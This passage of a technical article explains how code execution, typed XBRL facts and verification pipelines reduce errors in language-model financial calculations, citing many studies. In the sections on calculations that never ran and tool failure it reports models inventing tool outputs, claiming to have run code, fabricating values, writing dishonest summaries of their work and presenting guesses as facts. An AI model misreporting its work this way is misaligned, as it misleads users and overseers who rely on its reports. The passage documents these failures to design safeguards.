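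Sometimes the question itself leaves the formula open. Suppose someone borrows $300,000 for 30 years at 6% and wants to know the monthly payment. A program can calculate it in one line:

```
payment = loan * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -360)
```

Here `r` is the monthly interest rate and 360 is the number of payments. If 6% is a nominal rate compounded monthly, `r` is 6% divided by 12, or 0.5%, and the payment is $1,798.65. If 6% is an effective annual rate, `r` is the monthly rate that compounds to 6% over a year, about 0.4868%, and the payment is about $1,768. The payments differ by roughly $31 a month, or $11,000 over the life of the loan. Neither program contains a mistake, and which one applies can be determined only from the loan agreement.

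Some errors that look like arithmetic also remain when a model writes code. Tang and colleagues examined 40 hard questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong despite writing programs. They classed 15 as calculation errors, 14 as wrong formulas, eight as misunderstandings of the problem and three as wrong inputs. The calculation errors include mistakes with units, percentages, signs and rounding, and an interpreter will run a wrong unit conversion without correcting it.

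Dividing the work between two models raised accuracy on the hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 planned the solution, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the plan into a program, ignoring any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. Together they got 87.8% right, compared with 85.3% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote its own programs.

Even when a tool returns the correct result, the model may still get the answer wrong if it has more reasoning to do afterwards. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models to predict the output of short programs without running them. Accuracies ranged from 85% to 98%, and miscalculation was the most common error. In 439 cases of miscalculation, the team wrote and ran a line of Python for the step that had gone wrong, then gave the model the correct result along with the sound part of its reasoning.

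The models still got 181 of the 439 wrong, or about 41%. Some failed to use the result they had received, some had also misread a loop or a branch, and some made a new mistake. The models had already failed all of these cases once, and none involved finance, so 41% is not a general error rate for models with tools. But the researchers had done the hard part by deciding exactly where a tool was needed. It therefore makes sense for a developer to let one program carry the calculation through to the final figure, which leaves the model fewer steps to get wrong.

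### Marking the steps

Grading only the final number gives full marks to a wrong method that happens to produce the right answer. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the intermediate steps as well. It has five problem templates for each of 58 financial topics. Each template is a Python program that can fill in new numbers and calculate every intermediate result, so the model's written solution can always be compared with a correct chain of steps.

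Software compares the model's steps with those in the correct solution. It rates how similar each pair of steps is in meaning, from 0 to 1, but changes the rating to 0 if their numbers differ by more than 5%. It then lines up the two solutions in order, with some allowance for extra or merged steps, and calculates an alignment score from the matches. This score makes up 90% of the total, and the final answer makes up the other 10%. Xie and colleagues chose this weighting because it agreed best with human ratings.

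For example, a model might correctly calculate the increase in Apple's expenses as 4,684, but then wrongly divide by the 2025 figure. If the wording of each step has a similarity of 0.9, the first step scores 0.9 and the second scores 0, for an alignment score of 0.45. The wrong final answer adds nothing, so the total is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. With the right divisor and the same similarity, the total would be 0.91.

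GPT-5 got 82.0% of the final answers right and had an average total of 66.6 out of 100. GPT-4.1 got 84.7% right but had a slightly lower average total of 65.3. A correct step also loses marks when its wording differs from the reference, so these totals don't mean that a third of the steps were wrong.

The 5% tolerance is too generous for checking figures. Xie and colleagues take it from auditing, where errors below 5% of a measure such as earnings often count as immaterial. But auditors use such a threshold to judge whether errors would mislead readers of the accounts, not whether a formula is right. Apple's total for fiscal 2023 is 4.6% below the total for 2024, so a step that used the wrong year would pass the number test. So would a loan payment of $1,768 in place of $1,798.65. The 0.2% limit that Tang and colleagues use would reject both.

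### Number types, tests and saved programs

Python normally stores decimal numbers in binary floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits. That is more than enough for growth rates and ratios, but it can cause errors in amounts that must be right to the cent, because many decimal fractions have no exact binary form. For example, Python stores 2.675 as a slightly smaller number, so it rounds to 2.67 instead of 2.68. Python's decimal type gives 2.68, as long as the program creates the number from the text "2.675" and not from a floating-point value.

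Rounding too early causes larger errors than storing numbers in binary. Zhang, Cao and Liao found that rounding in intermediate steps was one of the two main causes of o1's wrong calculations. For the loan at an effective rate of 6%, rounding the monthly rate to 0.49% before using it gives a payment of $1,775.57, more than $7 too high. A program should keep full precision until the end, unless a contract or tax rule requires rounding at a particular step.

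A unit test runs a piece of code on inputs with a known answer. For a growth function, the simplest test is a rise from 100 to 110, which must give 10%. A function that divides by the new figure gives 9.09% and fails. Round numbers are useful because a reviewer can see the right answer without a calculator. The tests should also include cases where the usual formula gives a misleading result. If a company moves from a loss of 50 to a profit of 100, the formula gives growth of −300%, so the function should not return a growth rate when the base is zero or negative.

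Checking that a program runs is not enough. The software that Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators automatically ran every solution and checked that it returned a number without an error. The program that prints 7.54 would pass that check. Zhao and colleagues also had a second person review the logic of each solution. Tests that the model writes for its own program are weak evidence too, since it can make the same mistake in both. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes all its assertions may still be wrong if the assertions are weak.

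Reference cases are complete examples from a trusted source. Apple's growth in fiscal 2024, from 54,847 to 57,467, should be 4.78%. For the loan, a developer might test whether the balance reaches zero after 360 payments, but both versions of the program will pass because each is consistent with its own monthly rate. Comparing them with the lender's payment schedule would distinguish them. But no test of the growth function will catch someone using 2023 as the base year, because the function still calculates correctly from the wrong input. Preventing that error requires linking each input to the filing.

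Once a program has passed its tests, the firm should save it with its inputs, its output and the versions of any libraries it used. The next quarter, an analyst can run the same program on new figures instead of asking the model to write another, which might use a different formula. If someone later finds a mistake in the program, the saved records will show which figures need correcting.

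## When the model ignores its tool or trusts a faulty one

A program does not help if the model ignores its result, for example by writing 7.5 for the growth in Apple's operating expenses after the program printed 8.15. If the program used the wrong inputs, the model does harm by repeating its result. Researchers have documented both failures and have also found models reporting results of calculations that never ran.

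### Copying a wrong result

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave a broken calculator to five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Each prompt showed one of 300 generated problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), with the calculator's supposed result. They made the results wrong by changing one digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The same changes could turn Apple's total of 62,151 into 61,151, 621,510 or −62,151.

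When the calculator gave wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it, although GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped well when the calculator flipped the answer's sign. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

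Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject results, of which 300 were wrong and 300 correct. Without a warning or written reasoning, GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly and GPT-3.5 79%. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results too.

Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how different the number looked as text than on the size of the error. Changing Apple's total from 62,151 to 61,151, in millions of dollars, alters one character but removes $1 billion. The models also caught far fewer errors in answers above a million, which would include Apple's total if a tool returned it in dollars, as 62,151,000,000.

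These models are more than two years old, and real calculators rarely get a sum wrong. A more realistic fault is a correct result for the wrong request. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created this fault in simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After a model wrote its first tool call, his software replaced one input with a wrong but valid one, such as changing London to Manchester.

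In 1,085 paired runs by seven older models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where the altered call produced no error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models could detect the change only from the result, and they rarely repeated the call with the correct input. The equivalent in finance would be a database that returns 57,467, the total for 2024, when asked for fiscal 2025. That number is genuine and in the right format, so the error would probably be at least as hard to spot as the wrong city.

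### Ignoring a correct result

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that models that write and run Python as they reason through mathematics problems sometimes ignore the program's output. They studied small open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and had a language model review more than 32,000 of the models' solutions. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

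Ignoring the program's output is sometimes the right choice, because the program may be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore counted separately the cases where the program was right and the model still answered incorrectly. These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The squared distance is $x^2 + (\frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9)^2$, which has a minimum of 17 at $x^2 = 16$. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18.

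The loss is smaller as a share of all answers. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and ignores a correct result in 15% of its errors loses 6% of all answers this way. Prompting may also have caused some of these errors, because the prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the model families in the study, let the model choose whether to believe the code's result.

The two studies probably differ partly because of their design. Sun and colleagues gave each model a finished result and told it to refer to that result, whereas the models in the later study had often reasoned towards an answer before running any code. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also reports that models can favour either their own knowledge or the tool, depending on the conditions. Developers should therefore test for both failures.

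Xu and colleagues propose deciding whether to trust the tool from the model's confidence in the code it has just written. For a program of $n$ tokens, the confidence score is

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the token that the model considered most likely at position $i$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If $C$ is at least 0.96, software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. If the score is lower, the inserted sentence tells the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning.

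The method needs no retraining and raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. About five of those 7.5 points came from two small sets of competition problems, one with only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The exact threshold matters less, since values from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well.

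Because the score is an average over the whole program, it can hide uncertainty about the choice that matters most in a financial calculation. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, and the model gives all but one of them a probability of 99%. The remaining token determines whether the program uses fiscal 2024 or fiscal 2025, and the model gives each year a probability of 50%. The score is $(0.99^{49} \times 0.5)^{1/50}$, or about 0.977, so the software still tells the model to trust the result. A developer could also set a minimum probability for every token, but this would not catch a wrong year that the model had given a high probability.

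### Better answers with weaker reasoning

Even when a model uses a correct result, its explanation may be wrong. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems that Python can help with but cannot fully solve. They tested seven commercial models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without code execution. They then used GPT-5 as a judge to compare the reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer.

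| Model | Correct without code (%) | Correct with code (%) | Judge preferred reasoning without code (%) | Judge preferred reasoning with code (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average of all seven | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

Accuracy rose most for o4-mini, by 19.3 points. On average, the judge slightly preferred the reasoning written without code, but it preferred the version with code for the two models that gained most in accuracy. A separate program that scores each step of a solution was less favourable to Claude Opus 4, whose score fell from 77.9 to 57.8 when it used code. The reasoning therefore got modestly worse on average, though the result for a single model can depend on the measure.

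The kinds of error changed more consistently. Arithmetic mistakes became less common with code, while errors in logic, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable methods became more common in nearly all the models. Models often tried many values in a program and then treated the pattern as proof. For the curve problem, this would mean calculating the distance at a thousand points, finding nothing below 17 and declaring 17 the minimum.

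Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read ten solutions per model, chosen from those their automatic measures had rated badly, and found this kind of substitution in 54.3% of them. Because of that selection, the figure does not show how common the substitution is among all solutions.

A thin explanation does little harm for a simple sum, because the calculation is enough to justify the figure. It is a bigger problem when the question calls for an argument. Suppose a broker's note gives Apple's operating expenses as 283,111, and an analyst asks a model where that number came from. A program that tries combinations of line items will find that the cost of sales plus the two operating costs equals exactly 283,111. The broker probably used this broader definition of operating expenses, but the match doesn't prove it. In a longer statement with rounded figures, some combinations will match by chance. An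 explanation that presents the match as fact therefore contains an unsupported assumption, even though its arithmetic is correct.

The analyst should judge the number by reading the program's inputs and formula rather than the explanation. If the explanation also gives causes or definitions, the analyst should ask for separate evidence for them.

A prompt that improves a model's explanations can make its answers less accurate. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as helpful hints. The judge then preferred its reasoning 52.7% of the time to the reasoning it gave when using code without that instruction, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions avoided this trade-off and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%. For financial calculations, developers should not tell a model that a tested program's output is just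 a hint.

### Calculations that never ran

A model can also write "I ran the calculation" without having run anything. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chat logs in which a model invented the output of code and presented it as real. Some chatbot users challenged false claims like these, but others did not.

The surrounding software can make a model much more likely to report a tool result without running the tool. Gurram found that models did this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, with GPT-4o at 0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. His software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without carrying out the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models received no tool result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used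 its built-in format for tool calls.

Removing the tools is a harsher test. *AgentAM* (2026) tests an assistant for metal 3D printing with its prediction tools disconnected. In 17.5% of one set of runs, the model wrote a fake tool result, in one case including a 90% confidence interval. With a neutral prompt, it stopped imitating tool calls, but 90% of its answers to 505 requests still contained predictions, verdicts or recommended settings. None of those answers mentioned that the prediction model was unavailable.

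A tool that fails without reporting an error causes similar trouble. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions such as the balance of a bank account and made it call tools that never returned anything usable. When the tool reported an error, the model always admitted that it had no value. When the tool reported success but returned a blacked-out value, 45.3% of answers contained an unsupported value or a false excuse. For outdated data, a common problem in finance, the rate was 18.6%.

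Newer models are less likely to make things up when they lack the tools for a request, at least in their developers' own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview still failed in about one in seven of these cases. It avoided making things up in 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% with the models released in June. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes these models as less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

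The problem persists in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions and found that Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. None of these results measures how often a current model invents a calculation on company accounts, so a firm would have to test that itself.

### Keeping the answer tied to the tool

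The simplest safeguard is to have a program copy the result into the answer. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder:

```
Operating expenses grew by {growth}% in fiscal 2025.
```

The application replaces the placeholder `{growth}` with 8.15 from the program's output. The model never writes the figure, so it cannot miscopy it or substitute its own. If no calculation ran, the placeholder has no value and the application should withhold the sentence. The model could still choose the wrong placeholder or write "fell" instead of "grew", so the words around the number also need checking.

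When the model writes its own figures, software can compare them with the execution log, which records the tools that ran, their inputs and their results. Gurram's version of this check covers the choice of tool, its inputs and the values in the final answer. It marked 5.6% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, whereas a crude comparison with reference texts accepted 63.4% of the same answers. The crude method accepted many invented results because they mentioned the right city or event.

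Comparing every number in the answer with the log causes too many false alarms. Gurram tried stopping any answer that contained a number absent from the tool results. The rule stopped 62 answers, but only 24% of the alarms were real errors according to the crude marking, partly because it also flagged list numbers and parts of dates. It might flag "2025", for example, or "$62.2 billion" when the log contains 62151. A better program would extract only the amounts, convert them to the same unit and allow for rounding. Even then, a match would only show that the figure came from the tool, not that the tool received the right inputs.

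The application should also turn empty, blacked-out or outdated results into explicit errors before they reach the model. Sethi and colleagues suggest this because their model answered honestly when it received an error message, though they didn't test the change. They did test an instruction to begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value, and dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Almost half of the answers that left out the line contained fabrications, so an application should treat a missing line as a failure.

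A developer can test these safeguards before relying on them by breaking the tool on purpose. For the Apple question, the tool could return 61,151 in one test, the total for 2024 in another, and an empty result marked as successful in a third. In a fourth, it could be disconnected. If the result is empty or the tool is missing, the system should not give a figure. If the tool returns a wrong number, a program that copies its results will copy the error, so the test is whether a later check stops it.

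The tests should also include working tools, to count false rejects. Sethi and colleagues used only failed tools, so their 0.87% figure does not measure how often the status line would make a model reject a good result. The number of tests also matters, because a system that passes 50 out of 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

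## Tying each input to a filed figure

A program can calculate correctly with a figure that comes from the wrong row or year, or is at the wrong scale. The program receives only the number, so finding the mistake requires comparing that number with the filing.

Mistakes like this seem to be more common than invented numbers. Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, reports on four university researchers who had a language model look up figures in 5,000 American annual reports. When the model had the filing, it invented fewer than 2% of the figures but got 9% to 18% wrong overall, depending on the file format, often because it took the wrong line item or misread the scale.

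### Why text search mixes up similar items

Many systems find passages by vector search, which turns the question and every passage into embeddings (long lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose embeddings are most like the question's. Phrases that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Net income" and "net sales" both appear in income statements, near years, dollar amounts and words like "increased", so their embeddings are close even though a company can have large sales and no profit. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) reports that searches for net sales consistently returned passages about net income.

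Agand's remedy is a second test that requires a passage to contain at least 30% of the words in the question. The software ignores common financial words such as "net" and "total". If it counted "net", a passage about net sales would score 50% on a question about net income and pass, instead of scoring zero.

The test works less well for Apple. A passage about operating income contains one of the two words in "operating expenses", so it scores 50% and passes. The test also can't distinguish fiscal 2025 from fiscal 2024, because both years are in the same table.

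### Asking for a variable instead of a passage

The main remedy is to store each figure as a typed fact, a record with the same fields as an XBRL fact plus a source:

```
entity:   Apple Inc.
concept:  ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense
period:   2024-09-29 to 2025-09-27
unit:     USD
value:    34550000000
source:   Form 10-K for fiscal 2025, income statement
```

The model requests a concept for a company and period, and the database returns the value. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a model in this role as a translator and summariser rather than a reader. The model can still request the wrong year, but the request has a separate field for the year, so the application can compare it with the year the user chose.

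*Navalia* (2026) creates and checks training tasks for AI agents using a store that also records each metric's definition, the version of the report and the reporting scope, such as the whole group or only the parent company. It drops any record with an incomplete value, period or unit.

A missing fact should produce an explicit error, just as a failed tool should. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a prototype for questions about SEC filings, share prices were off by 210% when the model had no market quote and exactly right when it had one. The prototype's validator checks that each cited record exists and that the numbers match the calculation, but it would still pass a properly cited figure for the wrong year.

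### Querying XBRL

XBRL filings already contain typed facts, so a developer mainly needs to let the model query them. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, provides tools that search for a concept by name, list its reported values and show which concepts add up to it. For Apple's operating expenses, the last tool would return research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs. In *AUDITFLOW* (2026), the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and ordinary Python functions supply every value. Hall and colleagues also match each input to a filed concept, period, unit and value before their solver runs.

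Handing the model the raw file is less reliable. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes GPT-4o's attempt to calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets. The model's program searched for periods by date and found nothing, because the file labelled them c-1, c-2 and so on.

The study of 5,000 reports gives the best evidence on formats. Markelevich (2025), one of its authors, explains that the team asked for 26 accounting figures from each report. These are the error rates:

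| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All errors | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| Figures in the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |

Most of the improvement comes from XBRL giving amounts in full dollars, so the model doesn't have to find a heading that says "in millions". Without the scale errors, the error rates would be about 10% for text and HTML and 9% for XBRL. The exception is the notes, where XBRL cut errors by about three-quarters.

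Tesseract's *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* (2026) found a smaller advantage in a pilot with three British companies and one 30-billion-parameter model. The model extracted 88.9% of figures correctly from XBRL, 86.7% from PDF text and 80.0% from HTML text. One company had negative equity, and the model got the sign right in one of three attempts with XBRL and in none with the other formats. Putting all of a report's facts into the prompt used 2.9 times as many tokens as HTML or PDF text, which is another reason to query for single facts.

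A model that queries filed data also has to choose which reporting concept to use, and its choice can vary between runs. *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026) describes a test by the head of XBRL collection at BaFin, the German financial regulator. He loaded three years of data from 100 large American companies into a database and asked a model five times which companies had rising revenue and falling net income in 2024. He got five different answers, all using real figures, because the model had picked different concepts from the 80 related to revenue on the SEC's list. He then wrote code to choose the concept from the wording of the question. The answers became consistent, but he couldn't confirm that they were right.

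There is little evidence yet on whether live XBRL queries beat other databases. Vakilzadeh (2025), a slide presentation in *XBRL in the Age of AI*, describes only a planned experiment and the results its author expects. XBRL US (2026), which promotes the format, nevertheless cites the presentation as showing that XBRL improves accuracy.

### VeNRA: building the facts from documents

Many documents have no tags, so the typed facts have to be created from their text. Agand, of the Vancouver company FactAI, built VeNRA to do this for annual reports. VeNRA stores the facts in what Agand calls a Universal Fact Ledger.

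Ordinary code reads the tables, without a language model. It uses indentation to record each row's full path, such as Assets > Current Assets > Inventory, which distinguishes the many rows called "Other". It applies the table's scale to every row except those marked "per share".

A language model proposes facts from prose and labels each one as an actual figure, a limit or a formula. If a loan charges a benchmark rate plus 2.25%, the ledger stores that formula as text and leaves the number field blank, so a program can't mistake 2.25% for the whole interest rate.

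Each fact from prose then has to pass a two-part grounding test:

1. The model must quote the words that support the fact, and software looks for the quotation in the source passage. If there is no exact match, it searches for the number alone, and then for a stretch of text that contains more than 55% of the quoted words. If all three searches fail, no calculation can use the fact.
2. At least 30% of the words in the metric's name must appear in the passage, again ignoring words like "net". This stops the model from attaching a real number to an invented metric.

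Suppose a passage gives selling costs of $27,601 million and operating expenses of $62,151 million. If the model records 27,601 as operating expenses, the false fact passes the test because the number and both words of the name appear in the passage. Agand's account of the experiments describes the second part of the test differently, as a fresh reading that confirms the value, company and period, which might catch this mistake. The test rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts in those experiments, but Agand doesn't report how many of the rejected facts were correct.

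To answer a question, one model writes a Python program using values from the ledger. An interpreter runs it, and a smaller model writes the answer with a citation for each number. The program can take a number from the original text instead only if the first model decides that the ledger entry conflicts with it. This helps when the software has misread a table, but it also lets the model pick numbers from a passage again.

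Agand tested four combinations on 171 questions from FinanceBench, FinQA and TAT-QA, a similar set of questions about tables and text in company reports:

| Search | Calculation | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vector search | Prose | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| VeNRA | Prose | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Vector search | Code | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| VeNRA | Code | 49.1% | 1.2% |

The hallucination rate is the share of answers that are wrong and contain a number with no support in the source. With 171 questions, 4.1% is seven answers and 1.2% is two, so some of the difference could be chance. Code accounts for most of the difference, since code with ordinary vector search had only three such answers. VeNRA's search had a bigger effect on the number of correct answers, raising it from 69 to 84 when code did the calculation.

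The 1.2% leaves out the other 85 questions that the full system failed to answer correctly. An answer that gives Apple's 2024 total for 2025 would be wrong but would not count as a hallucination, because the number is in the filing. The baseline is also unclear, since Agand gives its model as Gemini 1.5 Pro in one place and Gemini 3 Flash in another.

### An auditor trained on sabotaged records

Agand also trained a small model, the VeNRA Sentinel, to review the program and answer before a user sees them. Its training data came from correct records that software had sabotaged in four ways. In Apple's case, the software could:

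- replace 34,550 with 31,370 in the program and run it again, so that the answer of 58,971 matches the faulty calculation;
- take the total from the next column, 57,467;
- change the year in the question, or swap the filing for an unrelated one;
- change "millions" to "billions", or one company's name to another's.

The Sentinel is instructed to check only whether the inputs and method fit the evidence, not to redo the arithmetic. It outputs its verdict as a single token, which takes about 0.14 seconds, compared with about four seconds when a model writes out its reasoning first.

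In 93.0% of test pairs, the Sentinel accepted the correct record and rejected the sabotaged one. It caught 83.6% of errors that nobody had planted, but it also rejected 18.5% of valid answers, which a firm would then have to review unnecessarily. On a smaller set of 46 pairs, it scored 91.3% to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 80.4%, though only the Sentinel had trained on these kinds of sabotage. Agand tested it separately from the rest of VeNRA, so the 1.2% doesn't account for any errors it might have caught.

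### Several routes to one figure

Sometimes the figure someone wants is missing from the filing but can be calculated from others. In *Achieving Multi-Hop Calculation and Safe Abstention in Financial Numerical Reasoning*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 7,521 financial metrics that links each derived metric to the ones needed to calculate it. About 41% of the derived metrics have more than one formula. The graph also lists each metric's alternative names. Experts reviewed a tenth of the entries and accepted 90.1% of those without correction.

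A language model first turns the question into a metric with a company, period and unit. It then searches the document for the metric's value under any of the metric's names. If the value isn't there, the system tries every formula in the graph at once and searches for the inputs in the same way. Python calculates the results. A language model then reviews each route for missing evidence or a wrong year or company, and the routes that pass are put to a vote.

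If Apple's filing left out total operating expenses, a reader could calculate them in two ways. Adding research and development to selling, general and administrative costs gives 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. Subtracting operating income from gross margin gives 195,201 − 133,050 = 62,151. If the first calculation used research costs from 2024, it would give 58,971, and the mismatch would reveal a mistake.

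If no route passes, the system refuses to answer. In one example, a report gives a company's profit and year-end equity for 2023 and 2024, and the task is to calculate how much its return on equity grew. Return on equity is profit divided by average equity over the year, so the 2023 figure requires the equity at the end of 2022. The report doesn't contain that value, so the correct response is to refuse. One model instead used a made-up value of $1,900 million and got growth of 3.9%.

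To test refusals, Jiang and colleagues changed the company, period or metric in some questions so that the document no longer held the answer. The table compares GPT-5 writing Python by itself with GPT-5 using the graph:

| Question set | Unanswerable questions | All correct, code | All correct, graph | Unanswerable refused, code | Unanswerable refused, graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FinQA | 97 | 79.1% | 85.0% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
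| TAT-QA | 151 | 94.5% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FinanceReasoning | 412 | 88.3% | 98.3% | 79.4% | 100% |
| CFBenchmark (Chinese) | 11 | 90.1% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

The large gain on FinanceReasoning is probably inflated, because the graph includes formulas from the library that Tang and colleagues used to write many of the benchmark's questions. The gain on FinQA is a better guide. The results there imply that the system got about 84% of the answerable questions right, compared with 78% for code alone. Jiang and colleagues don't split the remaining 16% into wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

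Telling a model that it may refuse also helps. When GPT-5 with code was given this instruction, its refusal rate on the unanswerable FinanceReasoning questions rose from 35.7% to 79.4%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 91.8% to 89.9%.

Requiring a company, period and unit for each input matters a great deal. When the team removed these requirements and the alternative names, refusals on FinQA fell from 98.8% to 85.6%. Comparing routes may matter less, since the system explored an average of only 1.53 routes per question, and many questions had no second route. The method is also less safe with a smaller model. Qwen3-14B with the graph still answered about one in six of the unanswerable FinanceReasoning questions.

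### Checking the claims in a finished answer

Developers can also trace figures to their sources after the model has written its answer. FinGPT's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* matches numbers in the answer to filed facts and puts a badge beside them. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and checks each type differently. For a plain number, it compares the value, unit, period and company with a table cell. For a ratio or growth rate, it picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It then rewrites unsupported claims and cites the exact cell or paragraph. Wu works at Stellaris AI, which helped fund the research.

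On FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench, an average of 4.1% of FinGround's claims contradicted the evidence or had none, compared with 18.7% for GPT-4o reasoning in prose. Accuracy improved much less, rising from 73.4% to 75.1% on FinQA. Deleting unsupported claims instead of rewriting them produced the same rate of unsupported claims but lowered accuracy to 70.2%. A system can therefore make few unsupported claims and still give many wrong or incomplete answers.

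FinGround is weakest on small errors. It caught about 90% of false claims overall, but only 71.4% of those with a value within 5% of the correct one. A lost carry that turned Apple's total into 61,151 would fall in this range. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at a financial firm found 27 errors that FinGround had missed. In over half of these cases, it had not retrieved the inputs for a calculation. The analysts could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

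### Faults in the filed data

Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with its source. The source may be wrong. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) refers to a high error rate in preparing XBRL filings. If Apple tagged its selling costs of 27,601 with a minus sign, a query would return −27,601 with an accurate citation, and a program would calculate the company's operating expenses as 6,949.

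A filing's own structure can expose some of these faults. *FinAuditing* (2025) has models find a reported value and calculate what it should be from the filing's rules for adding up totals. *AUDITFLOW* checks for wrong signs and breakdowns that don't match their totals. These tests can't detect a wrong tag on a figure that still adds up.

Companies can also create their own concepts, called extensions, when no standard one fits. If a retailer tags the cost of opening new shops with its own concept, a search for standard concepts won't find it, and a comparison with other retailers may leave it out. A person has to decide whether to add it to a standard category, and the fact store should record that decision.

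A restatement can leave two genuine values for the same company, concept and period. Suppose Apple later moved $500 million of its 2024 operating expenses into the cost of sales. The 2024 total would fall to $56,967 million, and growth in 2025 would appear to be 9.1% instead of 8.15%, unless Apple reclassified the 2025 costs too. FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This is a sensible default for comparing years, but someone studying what investors knew in 2024 needs the original figure, so a data store should keep both versions with their filing dates.

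### Private companies and scanned tables

Private companies often supply accounts as untagged PDFs or scans. A team can still build typed facts by hand or with software, and should record the page, row and column of every figure. The analysts in the FinGround trial preferred citations to a table cell because they could check them in seconds.

For important figures, the team can extract each value twice, by different methods, and send disagreements to a person. One method might be software that recognises the text in a scan, and the other a language model that reads the page image. Running the same model twice is weaker evidence because it can misread the same heading every time. Repetition does reveal some unstable answers, as Tesseract found exact agreement between repeated runs in only 28% to 67% of cases.

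The next test is to check that the figures add up to their printed totals. If a scan turns 34,550 into 34,850, the two costs add up to 62,451 and no longer match the printed total of 62,151. But if the software takes all three numbers from the 2024 column instead of the 2025 column, they will still add up. Comparing them with last year's report can catch this error, because the supposed 2025 figures will be identical to the 2024 ones.

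Totals add up at any scale, so the team needs to confirm the scale against an outside figure, such as a cash balance on a bank statement. If a value is illegible or missing, the record should stay empty until someone gets the figure from the company.

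## Testing a finished answer with a constraint solver

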